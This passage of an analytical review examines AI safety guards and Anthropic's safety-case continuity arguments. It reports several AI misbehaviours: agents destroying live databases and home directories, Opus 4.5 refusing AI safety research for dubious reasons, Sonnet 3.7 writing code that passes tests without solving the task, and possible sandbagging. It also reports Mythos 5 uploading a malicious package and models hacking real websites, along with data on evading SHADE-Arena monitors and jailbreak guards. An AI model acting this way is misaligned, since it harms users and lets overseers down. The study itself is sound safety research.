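The ordinary test prompts also can't show what the guard learned about unusual formats. Its safe and unsafe training prompts were all under 100 characters long, while many jailbreaks are long or oddly formatted. A guard that learned to block every oddly formatted prompt could score perfectly on the new attacks and still do well on ordinary prompts. But it would also block a harmless user who pasted in a page of computer code, and Yang and colleagues did not test prompts like that.

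### Treating whatever is unusual as suspect

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that models only safe text, using about 40,000 ordinary prompts, and flags whatever doesn't fit, instead of relying on a store of attacks. The method draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest safe neighbour, and counts how many of these balls contain the new prompt. It also draws a ball around the new prompt and measures how many safe prompts lie inside. It takes four such measurements with each of three embedding models, and a statistical model flags unusual combinations.

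In the invented guard with two features, the two safe cases, the questions about kitchen knives and bicycle repair, are 4.1 units apart, so with *k* = 1 each gets a ball of that radius. The request about the relative's savings is 1.4 and 3.6 units from the two cases, inside both balls, so it passes as typical. The request to summarise a crime novel is at least 5 units from either case, so it gets flagged. Even when it stores only safe cases, the guard misses the same novel request and raises the same false alarm as before, because the representation hasn't changed.

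Ganguly and colleagues measured how many safe prompts their method flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of harmful ones. On six collections of toxic text and hate speech, the better of two versions flagged 2 to 19 per cent of safe prompts. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the figure was 16 to 17 per cent. On five other sets of harmful or risky-sounding prompts, it was 45 to 88 per cent. Many harmful requests in these sets look so much like ordinary ones that an operator would have to block about half of ordinary requests, or more, to catch nearly all the harmful ones.

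Even the good results may partly reflect the choice of test data. The harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the safe examples came from the researchers' own collection of instructions and questions. Several of the toxic collections consist of social media posts, which a detector could separate from instructions by their form, just as Fomin's probes could recognise a dataset.

The same design weakens the claim that the method works in more than 14 languages. The method learned from safe English prompts and then scored harmful prompts in languages such as German, Korean and Arabic as unusual. If the safe prompts in the test were also English, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would have scored well too. The test would have to include harmless Korean prompts to show that a Korean speaker could use the service.

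The available figures for harmless but unusual users are worse than the headline results. On OR-Bench, which contains safe prompts that sound risky, the method flagged 22 to 25 per cent of safe prompts while catching 95 per cent of harmful ones. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model flagged 15 per cent of the safe prompts. People who write in a rare dialect, work in a specialised field or ask about an uncommon problem are also at risk of being flagged, because the method treats distance from ordinary text as the sign of danger. Its definition of harmful input also includes queries that are merely off topic.

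The method did no better than guessing when the "safe" examples contained toxic language, as in a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot replies. Ganguly and colleagues suggest letting a reasoning model judge prompts near the boundary between safe and unsafe. This would help people whose requests are slightly unusual, but the most unusual requests would still be blocked without this review, even if their purpose was harmless.

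## Agents on unfamiliar tasks

An agent deletes files, sends emails and changes settings itself, so the harm it does depends on how its commands affect the particular system it is working on, whereas a chatbot does harm mainly through what people do with its replies. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that the same model deleted a developer's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent that deleted files because it mishandled links that make one folder reachable through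 another. Deleting files is routine for a coding agent, but these agents were wrong about what they were deleting.

### The same delete command in two places

Suppose a guard stores past commands with their verdicts and compares each new command with them using MEMBRANE's similarity measure, which gives identical texts a score of 1. A reviewer judged one stored command, `rm -rf /srv/scratch/data`, safe because it deletes a folder of temporary files, though it does so without asking for confirmation. The agent now proposes `rm -rf /srv/shop/data`, which would delete the live database of an online shop. Only one word differs, so the similarity might be 0.98. The safe deletion is the closest precedent, so the guard approves the command and the shop loses its orders.

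A threshold of 0.99 would stop this command, but it would also stop the agent from clearing other scratch folders with slightly different names. The threshold wouldn't help if the agent moved into `/srv/shop` and then ran `rm -rf ./data`. The same text is harmless in `/srv/scratch`, so the two commands have a similarity of exactly 1.

The guard can separate them if it also records the state of the system, such as whether the agent created the folder, whether a running program is using it and whether other people have access to it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the scratch folder is (1, 0, 0) and the shop's folder is (0, 1, 1), which puts them 1.7 units apart. A guard that requires a precedent within 1 unit would use its fallback. But the guard has to check these features itself, because if it relied on the agent's belief that the database was a test copy, it would repeat the agent's mistake.

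The order of steps matters too. If an agent runs the commands to back up and delete a database in the wrong order, the backup will be empty. Harm can also build up over steps that each look acceptable, as when an agent exports a customer list, saves it in a shared folder and later makes that folder public. *DreamGuard* (2026) includes a test on task records in which risk accumulates before the agent breaks any safety rule.

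*OSGuard* shows how hard it is to judge actions by their context. It keeps the instructions of ordinary computer tasks unchanged and alters only the environment, for example by adding files that the agent should leave alone. Every altered task can still be completed safely. The best guard classified 79.9 per cent of individual actions correctly as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, but it did much worse on actions from the altered tasks. An agent without a guard completed 28 of the 45 altered tasks safely and 17 unsafely. Adding the best guard reduced unsafe completions only to 15 and left safe completions at 28.

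### How guards store and retrieve cases

Several guards for agents keep a memory of judged cases. One of them, *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), judges the full record of a finished task. For each record, a language model describes the scenario, the type of risk and the agent's behaviour, and the system computes an embedding of the record and of each description. A program then groups similar records and keeps the most central one from each group, about a tenth of the total. The language model receives the correct verdict for each chosen record and writes reasoning that leads to it.

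When a new record arrives, AgentAuditor finds the eight records in its memory with the highest cosine similarity to it. It ranks these by a weighted sum of their similarities in scenario, risk and behaviour, and keeps the top three. The language model reads those three cases, with their reasoning, before giving its verdict. The memory doesn't change during use.

This raised a Gemini 2.0 model's accuracy on R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records, from 81.2 to 96.1 per cent, about the level of a single human annotator.

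| What the model reads before judging | Accuracy on R-Judge |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 81.2% |
| All stored cases, with reasoning | 72.0% |
| Three random cases, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| Three most similar cases, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three most similar cases, with reasoning | 96.1% |

AgentAuditor always retrieves three cases, even if they differ greatly from the current one. If none is relevant to an unfamiliar task, they may help little more than randomly chosen cases did.

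*SafeHarbor* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) checks the user's request and stores its rules in a tree. The upper levels are broad categories of risk, and each leaf at the bottom holds a prohibition drawn from harmful examples and an exemption drawn from similar harmless ones. To add a harmful example, the system finds the closest category and the three closest harmless examples, and a language model drafts a prohibition and an exemption. If no category is close enough, the system creates a new one. Otherwise, it adds a leaf or revises the nearest existing one.

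The choice between adding and revising depends on *entropy*, a measure of how evenly weight is spread over the members of a group:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Here *p*ᵢ is member *i*'s share of the weight, and members closer to the group's centre get more. If the new example raises *H* by more than a set amount, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of novelty, the system adds a leaf.

The formula seems to work the other way round. Three members with equal weights have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Adding a fourth that is as typical as the others raises it to 2 bits, but adding an unusual one with a tenth of each member's weight raises it only to 1.74. So the rule favours a new leaf for typical examples over unusual ones, unless the new example moves the group's centre a lot. The earlier check for a close category still catches examples that are far from everything.

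SafeHarbor first estimates how harmful a request looks and how similar it is to the closest harmless example. If the harm score is low and the similarity is high, the request passes without further checks. Otherwise, a language model reads the closest prohibitions and exemptions and decides whether to allow the request. As with Google's probes for Gemini, a new kind of harmful request that looks ordinary skips the language model.

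On AgentHarm, an agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B refused 89.2 per cent of harmful tasks with SafeHarbor, up from 21.6 per cent without it. The agent also refused 9.1 per cent of harmless tasks, up from 0, and would have refused 25.0 per cent without the exemptions. SafeHarbor did less well on tasks in Agent-SafetyBench where the danger comes from tools and the environment. Even agents based on GPT-4o, the strongest model in that comparison, refused only 62 per cent of those tasks, up from 43 per cent without SafeHarbor.

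MEMBRANE's paired cases also record what kind of action an agent would take, in terms general enough to cover different tools with the same function. Without this part of the memory, refusals of harmless tasks on AgentHarm rose from 6.3 to 17.1 per cent. After an interaction, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete a case, or leave the memory unchanged. Another model call writes the new text, and an ordinary program rejects duplicates and malformed entries.

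MEMBRANE had a low rate of false alarms but missed many attacks. Choi and colleagues report that it let through 53, 44 and 43 per cent of harmful tasks under the three most difficult jailbreak methods, compared with 96 to 99 per cent without a guard.

SafeHarbor and MEMBRANE both judge a request before the agent starts work. If a user asks an agent to clear out old data, the request is harmless, and the danger arises only when the agent picks the wrong folder. AgentAuditor can detect that mistake in the record, but only after the files are deleted. A guard can prevent the deletion only if it checks each command and the state of the system just before the command runs.

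### Why a guard needs more evidence before reusing a case

LiSA, which turns users' reports of mistakes into short policies, differs from the other three in how much evidence it requires before it reuses what it has learned. Kim and colleagues argue that reusing a poorly supported lesson is riskier in a guard than in ordinary task memory. A poor tip for solving a puzzle makes an agent's answer worse, but a poor policy may lead a guard to leak someone's private data or approve an unsafe action. An agent can also often check a puzzle answer, while the right verdict on sharing information depends on the user and the organisation, so a mistaken report can become a policy without any test exposing it.

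LiSA's main protection is its pessimistic estimate of each policy's accuracy. If no cases contradict a policy, four supporting cases give an estimate of 0.549, just under the default threshold of 0.55, and five give 0.607. A policy with one contradicting case needs about seven supporting cases to reach the threshold.

The researchers simulated up to ten days of use. At the end of each day, the guard learned the correct verdict only for the cases it had got wrong. They scored it by macro-F1, which gives "allow" and "refuse" equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The fixed base guardrail averaged 0.818 and LiSA 0.962. When all reports were correct, removing the evidence requirement lowered LiSA's score only to 0.959. When a fifth of the reports had the wrong verdict, LiSA scored 0.917 with the requirement and 0.854 without it. Using each policy's plain success rate instead gave 0.883, because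 a policy with one success and no failures then has a perfect rate.

The requirement is weaker than it sounds. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected error of any policy that passes, but at the default settings this limit is (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50 per cent. The initial counts can also overstate the evidence, because when LiSA drafts a policy from a day's reports, it counts all those with the same correct verdict as support, including reports about unrelated matters. Five unrelated mistakes could therefore be enough to put a new policy into use. The narrower rules, which skip the requirement, can come from only two similar cases with opposite verdicts.

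### Whether the tests contain new kinds of task

Most of these results measure how a guard handles new examples of familiar problems.

| Guard | Source of the memory | Test data | Does the test isolate new types of task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAuditor | About a tenth of each test collection | The rest of the same collection | No, in the main tests |
| SafeHarbor | AgentAlign, a separate collection | AgentHarm and Agent-SafetyBench | No, the collections may share types of harm |
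| MEMBRANE | Tasks under five jailbreak methods | Other tasks under a sixth method | No, only the jailbreak method is new |
| LiSA | Mistakes on part of each benchmark | Other scenarios from the same benchmark | No |

SafeHarbor's test comes closest to testing unfamiliar tasks, because its memory contains nothing from the two test collections. But the memory can still contain the same kinds of fraud or harassment as the tests. As with CADA, a stricter test would leave one kind of harm out of the memory, such as one of AgentHarm's 11 categories.

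*UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard that relies on training instead of a case memory. The paper reports tests on agent record formats and policies that were absent from the guard's training data, but it explicitly makes no claim that the guard works in new safety domains or with new tools.

### How stored experience can cause harm

An agent's own memory can make it less safe even if nobody attacks it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry notes from one task to the next. When the researchers ran an email assistant on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated with or without memory, partly because the emails themselves became more sensitive. Counting violations over time therefore isn't enough to show that memory makes an agent less safe.

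To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took a snapshot of it after every 200 interactions and tested each snapshot on the same 40 requests, without saving the results. The agent answered each request once with the memory and once without it. The researchers attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content could be traced to something the agent had retrieved. This measures the harm that memory adds, but it doesn't subtract cases in which memory prevented a mistake.

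In simulated office work for a medical practice and a university, the rate of such violations usually rose as the memory grew. It reached 30 to 50 per cent with designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 10 to 20 per cent with a short-term memory. The researchers chose these requests because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter a violation. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend also remained when the researchers shuffled the past interactions, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order.

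Stored experience led to violations in several ways:

- An assistant answered one diabetic patient's question about medication with details from another patient's records.
- An agent used an old postcode from its memory although the current conversation contained a correction.
- A summary combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a range. The agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure that nobody had authorised.

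In each example, the retrieved material caused harm because it was similar to the new request. The two patients had the same illness but were different people, so the assistant should have treated their cases as separate.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms whose agents can use a person's files and command line. They planted recognisable passwords and checked whether the agent exposed them while following a note it had written in an earlier session. They kept the note the same and increased only the amount of unrelated, harmless material in memory, up to 20,000 tokens. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in two of the 20 test tasks (10 per cent) on OpenClaw and six of the 20 (30 per cent) on SecLaw. No agent ever flagged the problem. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra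 material draws attention away from safety instructions and makes handling passwords seem routine.

These memories held notes and past exchanges, not safety verdicts, so the study doesn't measure how a guard's stored cases become outdated. A guard that retrieves old verdicts could still make the same mistakes if a folder's owner or a company's policy has changed since.

Past examples of rule-breaking may do more direct damage. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks but different long-term memories, some of which recorded occasions when acting before checking had been normal. Harmful memories increased unsafe behaviour in all six models tested, but they also contained resentment and conspiracy theories, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the bad precedents.

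An operator can check for problems after the agent retrieves material but before it answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved material. It caught 97 to 98 per cent of the violations in the two office simulations, but its published scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a method that changes one retrieved memory at a time to find which one alters the agent's behaviour. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a method that repairs risky stored experience before the agent reads it.

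### Learning after the first failure

The best argument for a case memory is that it can adapt quickly without retraining. On the AgentHarm benchmark, MEMBRANE improved about two thirds as much with eight harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts as it did with 32. Choi and colleagues also tested it on a stream of tasks disguised by a jailbreak method absent from its memory, and let it learn after each decision. When the method was persuasive rewording, MEMBRANE allowed 73.9 per cent of harmful tasks with a fixed memory, but 34.5 per cent by the end of the stream when it could learn. However, refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1 to 17.0 per cent. The benchmark also supplied a harmless counterpart for every harmful task, whereas a real service would have to produce its own.

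Retaining a corrected case, the last step of the case-based reasoning cycle, protects only later users. If there are 50 kinds of dangerous task, and a guard misses the first of each kind but catches the rest, it will make 50 mistakes, however many tasks it handles. This is a good record if the worst outcome is an embarrassing email, but one of the 50 might destroy the only copy of a company's files. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work.

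LiSA's caution can make this problem worse. By default, a broad policy needs as much evidence to prohibit something as to permit it, so more failures may have to occur before a correct prohibition takes effect. An operator could use LiSA's separate thresholds to require less evidence for prohibitions, but this would cause more false alarms. Kim and colleagues' simulations didn't show how well this trade-off works.

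Checking the current state before an irreversible action can prevent some first failures. In *SafeCommit*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) consider an agent whose memory describes a folder as disposable. The folder may still be temporary, or someone may have since turned it into a link to shared results. Their system lists such possibilities and lets the agent act only if the action is safe under every one the evidence hasn't ruled out. Otherwise, it looks for a harmless check that would settle the question, such as looking up who owns the folder. If there is no such check, it holds back or refers the decision to someone else.

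In a simulation without a real language model, acting on the most likely possibility led to unsafe actions in 41.2 per cent of cases. One randomly chosen check reduced this to 4.8 per cent, and the full method reduced it to 2.6 per cent. The main simulation always included the true situation on the list, which a real system can't ensure when the situation is new. If the list omits the truth with probability β, and the system wrongly rules it out with probability at most α when it is listed, the chance of an unsafe action is at most

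β + (1 − β)α.

If α is 5 per cent, the bound is 5 per cent when the list always includes the true situation and 24 per cent when the list omits it one time in five.

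## Jumps in capability and arguments from earlier models

Developers also reason from past cases when they decide whether a whole new model is safe enough to use or release. They may write a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case can include a continuity argument from similar earlier models. Anthropic has relied on this argument in a series of reports since 2025 and has had to change it as its models improved.

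### The premises of the argument

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, presented the first of these reports as practice for obligations that the company's own safety policy might later impose. The report's continuity argument for Claude Opus 4 has four premises:

1. Anthropic improves its models gradually, and consecutive models have similar designs and similar amounts of training.
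2. Opus 4 differed only moderately from Claude Sonnet 3.7, too little for a dramatic difference in abilities or style of reasoning.
3. People had already used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and most of the planned uses of Opus 4 were larger versions of uses they had tried with earlier models.
4. Researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous aims in Sonnet 3.7. They had found no viable attempt at serious sabotage, and no evidence that a modestly more capable version would make one.

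Anthropic drew what it called partial reassurance from these premises. Sonnet 3.7 had been poor at scheming unnoticed, even when testers tried to make it scheme, so a somewhat more capable model would probably also get caught in testing. Sonnet 3.7 had also behaved much the same in ordinary use as in tests, which suggested that tests of Opus 4 would predict its behaviour too.

Outsiders can't easily check the second premise, because Anthropic removed its estimate of the difference in effective computing power from the public version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw the full text as an external reviewer.

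The fourth premise is useful only if Sonnet 3.7 would have revealed a dangerous aim if it had one. A model that could hide such an aim would have the same clean record as a model without one. The argument therefore depends on Sonnet 3.7 being bad at hiding its aims, as well as on its good behaviour.

Anthropic also used continuity with earlier models to argue that Opus 4 was not pretending to be less capable than it was. The model's reliability fitted a trend of slow improvement. If Opus 4 had been faking its unreliability, models would have had to go quickly from truly unreliable to reliable, and also become able and inclined to fake unreliability. Anthropic wrote that it would have been somewhat more concerned if it had not already released models with similar designs, training and scale. The trend is good evidence against a hidden jump only if abilities develop gradually.

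### Conditions for covering a later model

Anthropic listed circumstances that would make it doubt whether the report's conclusion applied to a later model. Four of them depend on how much the new model differs from an older one.

| What changes | Change that raises doubt | Model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ability | A gain worth at least three months of progress by leading models in early 2025 | Opus 4 |
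| Reasoning outside readable text | A new mechanism that allows dramatically more of it, in a model at least as good as Opus 4 | Opus 4 |
| Skill at sabotage | Less than half the failure rate on any of the sabotage tests | Opus 4 |
| Scale of training | At least 5 times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or gains in pre-training equivalent to 5 times the computing power | The previous covered model in substantial use |

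An episode is one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning. Pre-training is the earlier stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

A model that stayed within all these limits still needed its own audit, because alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the later training that adjusts a model's behaviour. Anthropic exempted only updates that used less than 5 per cent of the computing power of the earlier fine-tuning and that it expected to leave the model's alignment unchanged.

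Weak results could also raise doubts about a model. If its performance on risky tasks peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined without a clear reason, Anthropic would investigate whether it was underperforming on purpose. The benchmark condition in the European Union's Code of Practice has no such safeguard.

Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions. A light audit found no major new concerns, the model did no better than Opus 4 on a sabotage test called SHADE-Arena, and its reasoning mechanism did not differ significantly. Anthropic described the overall improvement as moderate and again withheld some of the comparison.

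Anthropic excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly because of its additional capabilities. It also excluded both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because of their greater *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise that a situation is a test. Good test results are weaker evidence about such a model, because it might behave differently when it doesn't think anyone is testing it.

The list of conditions contained no threshold for evaluation awareness. Anthropic saw the change in the two new models while external reviewers were finishing their work on the report. Haiku 4.5 was less capable than Sonnet 4.5, so it might have passed limits based on capability alone. The staff recognised an important difference that they had not listed beforehand, which Goodman's objection to similarity implies they would sometimes have to do.

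### Whether small steps can add up

Anthropic's scale condition raises doubt when a single increase reaches 5 times, but it does not by itself limit the total increase over several models, because each newly covered model becomes the comparison for the next. Five successive increases of 4.9 times would each stay below the threshold, yet they multiply to about 2,800 times.

The reasoning condition stops most such chains because it always compares the new model with Opus 4. Suppose a developer builds five successive models, each with 4 times the training scale of the one before and one more month of reasoning progress.

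| New model | Scale compared with previous model | Scale compared with Opus 4 | Reasoning gain over Opus 4 | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4× | 4× | 1 month | Yes |
| B | 4× | 16× | 2 months | Yes |
| C | 4× | 64× | 3 months | No |
| D | 4× | 256× | 4 months | No |
| E | 4× | 1,024× | 5 months | No |

Model C breaks the chain even though it is no bigger a step than A or B. The chain could continue only if training grew enormously while reasoning hardly improved, and every model would still need an audit and acceptable results on the sabotage tests. Under the pilot report's wording, a developer therefore couldn't realistically reach 3,125 times by small steps. But Anthropic offered the conditions as examples of what might raise doubt, and further investigation could remove the doubt. Its staff could decide that a model was covered despite exceeding a limit, just as they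 excluded Haiku 4.5 without relying on one.

The scale condition can also miss combined increases because it sets a separate limit for each of the two stages of training. A model could have 4.9 times as many episodes and pre-training gains worth 4.9 times the computing power without reaching either limit. The episode count also doesn't account for how long or difficult the episodes are.

A chain of comparisons can also extend across reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, kept the fivefold limit on scale but compared reasoning with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4. The continuity argument compared Opus 4.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. If each report uses a new comparison model, the limit on total change lasts only until the next report.

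The risk of relying on earlier models depends on what the developer learns about each model before using it as a precedent. Suppose each new model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a dangerous change that nobody would expect given its resemblance to the previous model. If the developer carries over its verdict on the previous model without further checks, the chance of at least one such change in five steps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. If testing and use of each model would expose four out of five of these changes, the chance of an unnoticed change falls to 1 per cent per model, and the chance of at least one in five steps is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent.

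Anthropic did collect new evidence by auditing Opus 4.6 and drawing on the record of Opus 4.5 in use. But if later models were better at hiding dangerous changes, testing would expose fewer of them, and the risk would move back towards 23 per cent.

### The limits that Anthropic acknowledged

In February, Anthropic wrote that continuity with earlier models is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. To argue this way, a developer needs a predecessor that had similar training and is not dramatically less capable. People must also have used and studied that predecessor extensively without finding significant warning signs.

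Anthropic added that a model's alignment could change a lot without any change in its capabilities or training methods, for example if someone had deliberately corrupted its training data. Its tests also showed that light fine-tuning can change some behaviours much more than others. Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for national security work, cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended. Measures of deception and sabotage changed little or not at all. Local generalization can therefore hold for some behaviours and fail for others after the same small change in training.

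Anthropic called the overall difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 moderate, but in one targeted test Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. Anthropic found this concerning, although not enough to overturn its other conclusions. This skill matters more than most to the continuity argument, because a clean record is weaker evidence when a model is better at avoiding notice.

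The claim that tests predict behaviour in use held up fairly well. The problems Anthropic saw after release had generally appeared in testing too, such as Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code that passes tests without solving the task. The closest thing to a counterexample was that Opus 4.5 occasionally refused, for dubious reasons, to take part in AI safety research. Anthropic missed this in its own tests, but the UK AI Security Institute found it before the public release.

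### A larger gap

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic also tracks its models with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Its leading models' scores rose about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview came two months later and scored about 8 points higher, which is about seven months of progress at the earlier rate. If the index is a fair proxy for reasoning ability, the gain was more than twice the three months of progress allowed by the February conditions.

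Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with the model, gave the continuity argument less weight because this gap was larger than those between previous releases. Anthropic still considered the argument valid for the aspects of development most relevant to alignment. The public version omits some of the supporting detail, so outsiders can't tell exactly which aspects the company compared.

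There is a reasonable case for separating the two kinds of similarity, because a model's abilities might grow through better pre-training while the training that shapes its behaviour stays much the same. Published ratings of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments offer some evidence of this. For the February report, Opus 4.5 rated the environments from 0 to 100 on whether they reward seeking power, and gave none more than 18. An early version of Mythos Preview rated the environments for its own training and also gave none more than 18. Both sets of ratings excluded a small number of environments on which the rating process failed. The similar ratings suggest that the incentives in training had not changed much, although the two models may have used the scale differently and might share blind spots.

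An argument from earlier models is weaker if the same training affects a more capable model differently. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility when discussing its experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, which act on aims their developers don't want. In those experiments, small changes to normal training had not readily produced subtle or consistent misalignment. But the experiments used models no more advanced than Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview's much greater capability significantly limited its confidence that the findings would carry over.

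A new model with the same inclinations as the old one may not be equally safe. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also riskier than any earlier one, because it was more capable and worked more independently. Suppose an older model attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 100,000 and succeeds in 1 per cent of those attempts, so that it causes harm in 1 task out of 10 million. A successor that makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 10 per cent of them causes harm in 1 task out of 2 million, five times as often. If people also give it ten times as many tasks, the total harm is fifty times as great.

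In the April update, Anthropic wrote that it would probably repeat its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change its assessment, rather than listing conditions under which the existing analysis would cover later models. This prevents the old assessment from being applied to a later model just because that model stays within a set of numerical limits. But outsiders also lose a public standard they could use to object if Anthropic decided that repeating the analysis was unnecessary.

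### Measuring the distance between models

A test stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of its problems. In February, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability, especially as its current methods reached this limit. If an old model and a new one both solve 98 per cent of a test's problems, the test shows no difference between them, however much they differ on harder problems. The new model can then easily meet the benchmark condition in the EU Code of Practice just because the test is too easy to tell the two apart.

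*Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report by the blogger thezvi, compares two measurements of an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. On Anthropic's capabilities index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress. In the other test, CoBench, a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview.

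Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent on CoBench. Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5's score and that level. Someone making a continuity argument could therefore call the two models similar based on the index, but not based on CoBench. thezvi suspects that the index underestimates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't give it a broad range of general skills. If so, CoBench better measures what the model could do inside the company, while the index better measures its general abilities.

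Changing one detail of a test can even reverse the ranking of two models. In SHADE-Arena, a model has a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and it succeeds if it completes the side task without making a monitor suspicious. Anthropic reported the following success rates for the two models in its original continuity argument.

| Reasoning available to the model | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
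| Extended reasoning that the monitor can read | 11% | 0% |
| Notes that the monitor can't read | 16% | 26% |
| No extended reasoning or hidden notes | 11% | 17% |

Opus 4 was better at sabotage than Sonnet 3.7 in two of the three conditions. In the third, it was ineffective because it kept mentioning the side task in its visible reasoning, so whether it was the more dangerous model depended on whether anyone could read that reasoning. Anthropic wasn't confident that it had brought out the models' full ability, so the real difference could be larger.

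Whether a jump in capability raises doubt also depends on the choice of formula. One of the pilot conditions raised doubt if a new model had less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test. With hidden notes, Opus 4 failed 74 per cent of the time, so a later model would have to fail less than 37 per cent of the time to meet the condition. A model that succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts, more than twice Opus 4's rate, would not meet it. In February, Anthropic added a separate warning level, a score above 60 per cent in either of two SHADE-Arena conditions.

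As a measure of how far a new model is from earlier ones, training scale is better than test scores in that a developer knows it roughly before the model exists and the model can't lower it by underperforming. But scale doesn't show which abilities will result. Anthropic partly dealt with this in its pre-training condition by counting gains equivalent to extra computing power, so that better methods count as well as more hardware. Estimating the equivalent requires test results, though, which brings back the problem of tests that no longer register improvement.

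A cautious developer could use several measures and act on the largest relevant distance rather than the average. The developer of Model 2 would then do a new analysis because of the CoBench result, even though the index had barely moved. But a developer who runs enough tests will nearly always find a large difference on one of them, and so will seldom be able to rely on continuity.

### Warning signs in the earlier models

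Premises about earlier models can also be wrong because those models were less safe than they seemed. Anthropic described an incident in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which programmers install most Python software. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that this was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

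In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic later rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low. thezvi disagreed and leaned towards medium.

Some of these incidents had also gone unnoticed. thezvi points out that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This weakens any argument based on an absence of warning signs.

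An example shows how much weaker it can become. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, a developer gives a model a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous tendency. If the developer would notice such a tendency 90 per cent of the time, a clean record reduces the chance to about 1 per cent:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 0.011.

If the developer would notice it only 30 per cent of the time, the same clean record leaves a chance of about 7 per cent:

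(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.072.

The August report's argument centres on this dependence. The report first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to get around the methods people use to check on them. Its later continuity argument assumes this claim. According to this argument, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations would have been visible in earlier models with similar training, and nobody saw it, so it is unlikely in Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if the first one were false.

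Anthropic also listed the possibility that dangerous abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. thezvi considers this a bigger concern than Anthropic does, because a model has reason not to try a harmful plan if it understands that the plan would fail and that people would discover the attempt. It might act on such plans only once it was good enough to succeed, perhaps long after it first gained the necessary skills. Every model before that point would have a clean record, and the last of these could closely resemble the first dangerous model.

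Anthropic replied to a similar concern in its February and April reports. It judged models at or below the level of Opus 4.6 very unlikely to adopt a strategy of waiting without intermediate failures revealing the danger first. It reasoned that some earlier model would have been capable enough to want to deceive people but not careful enough to avoid getting caught.

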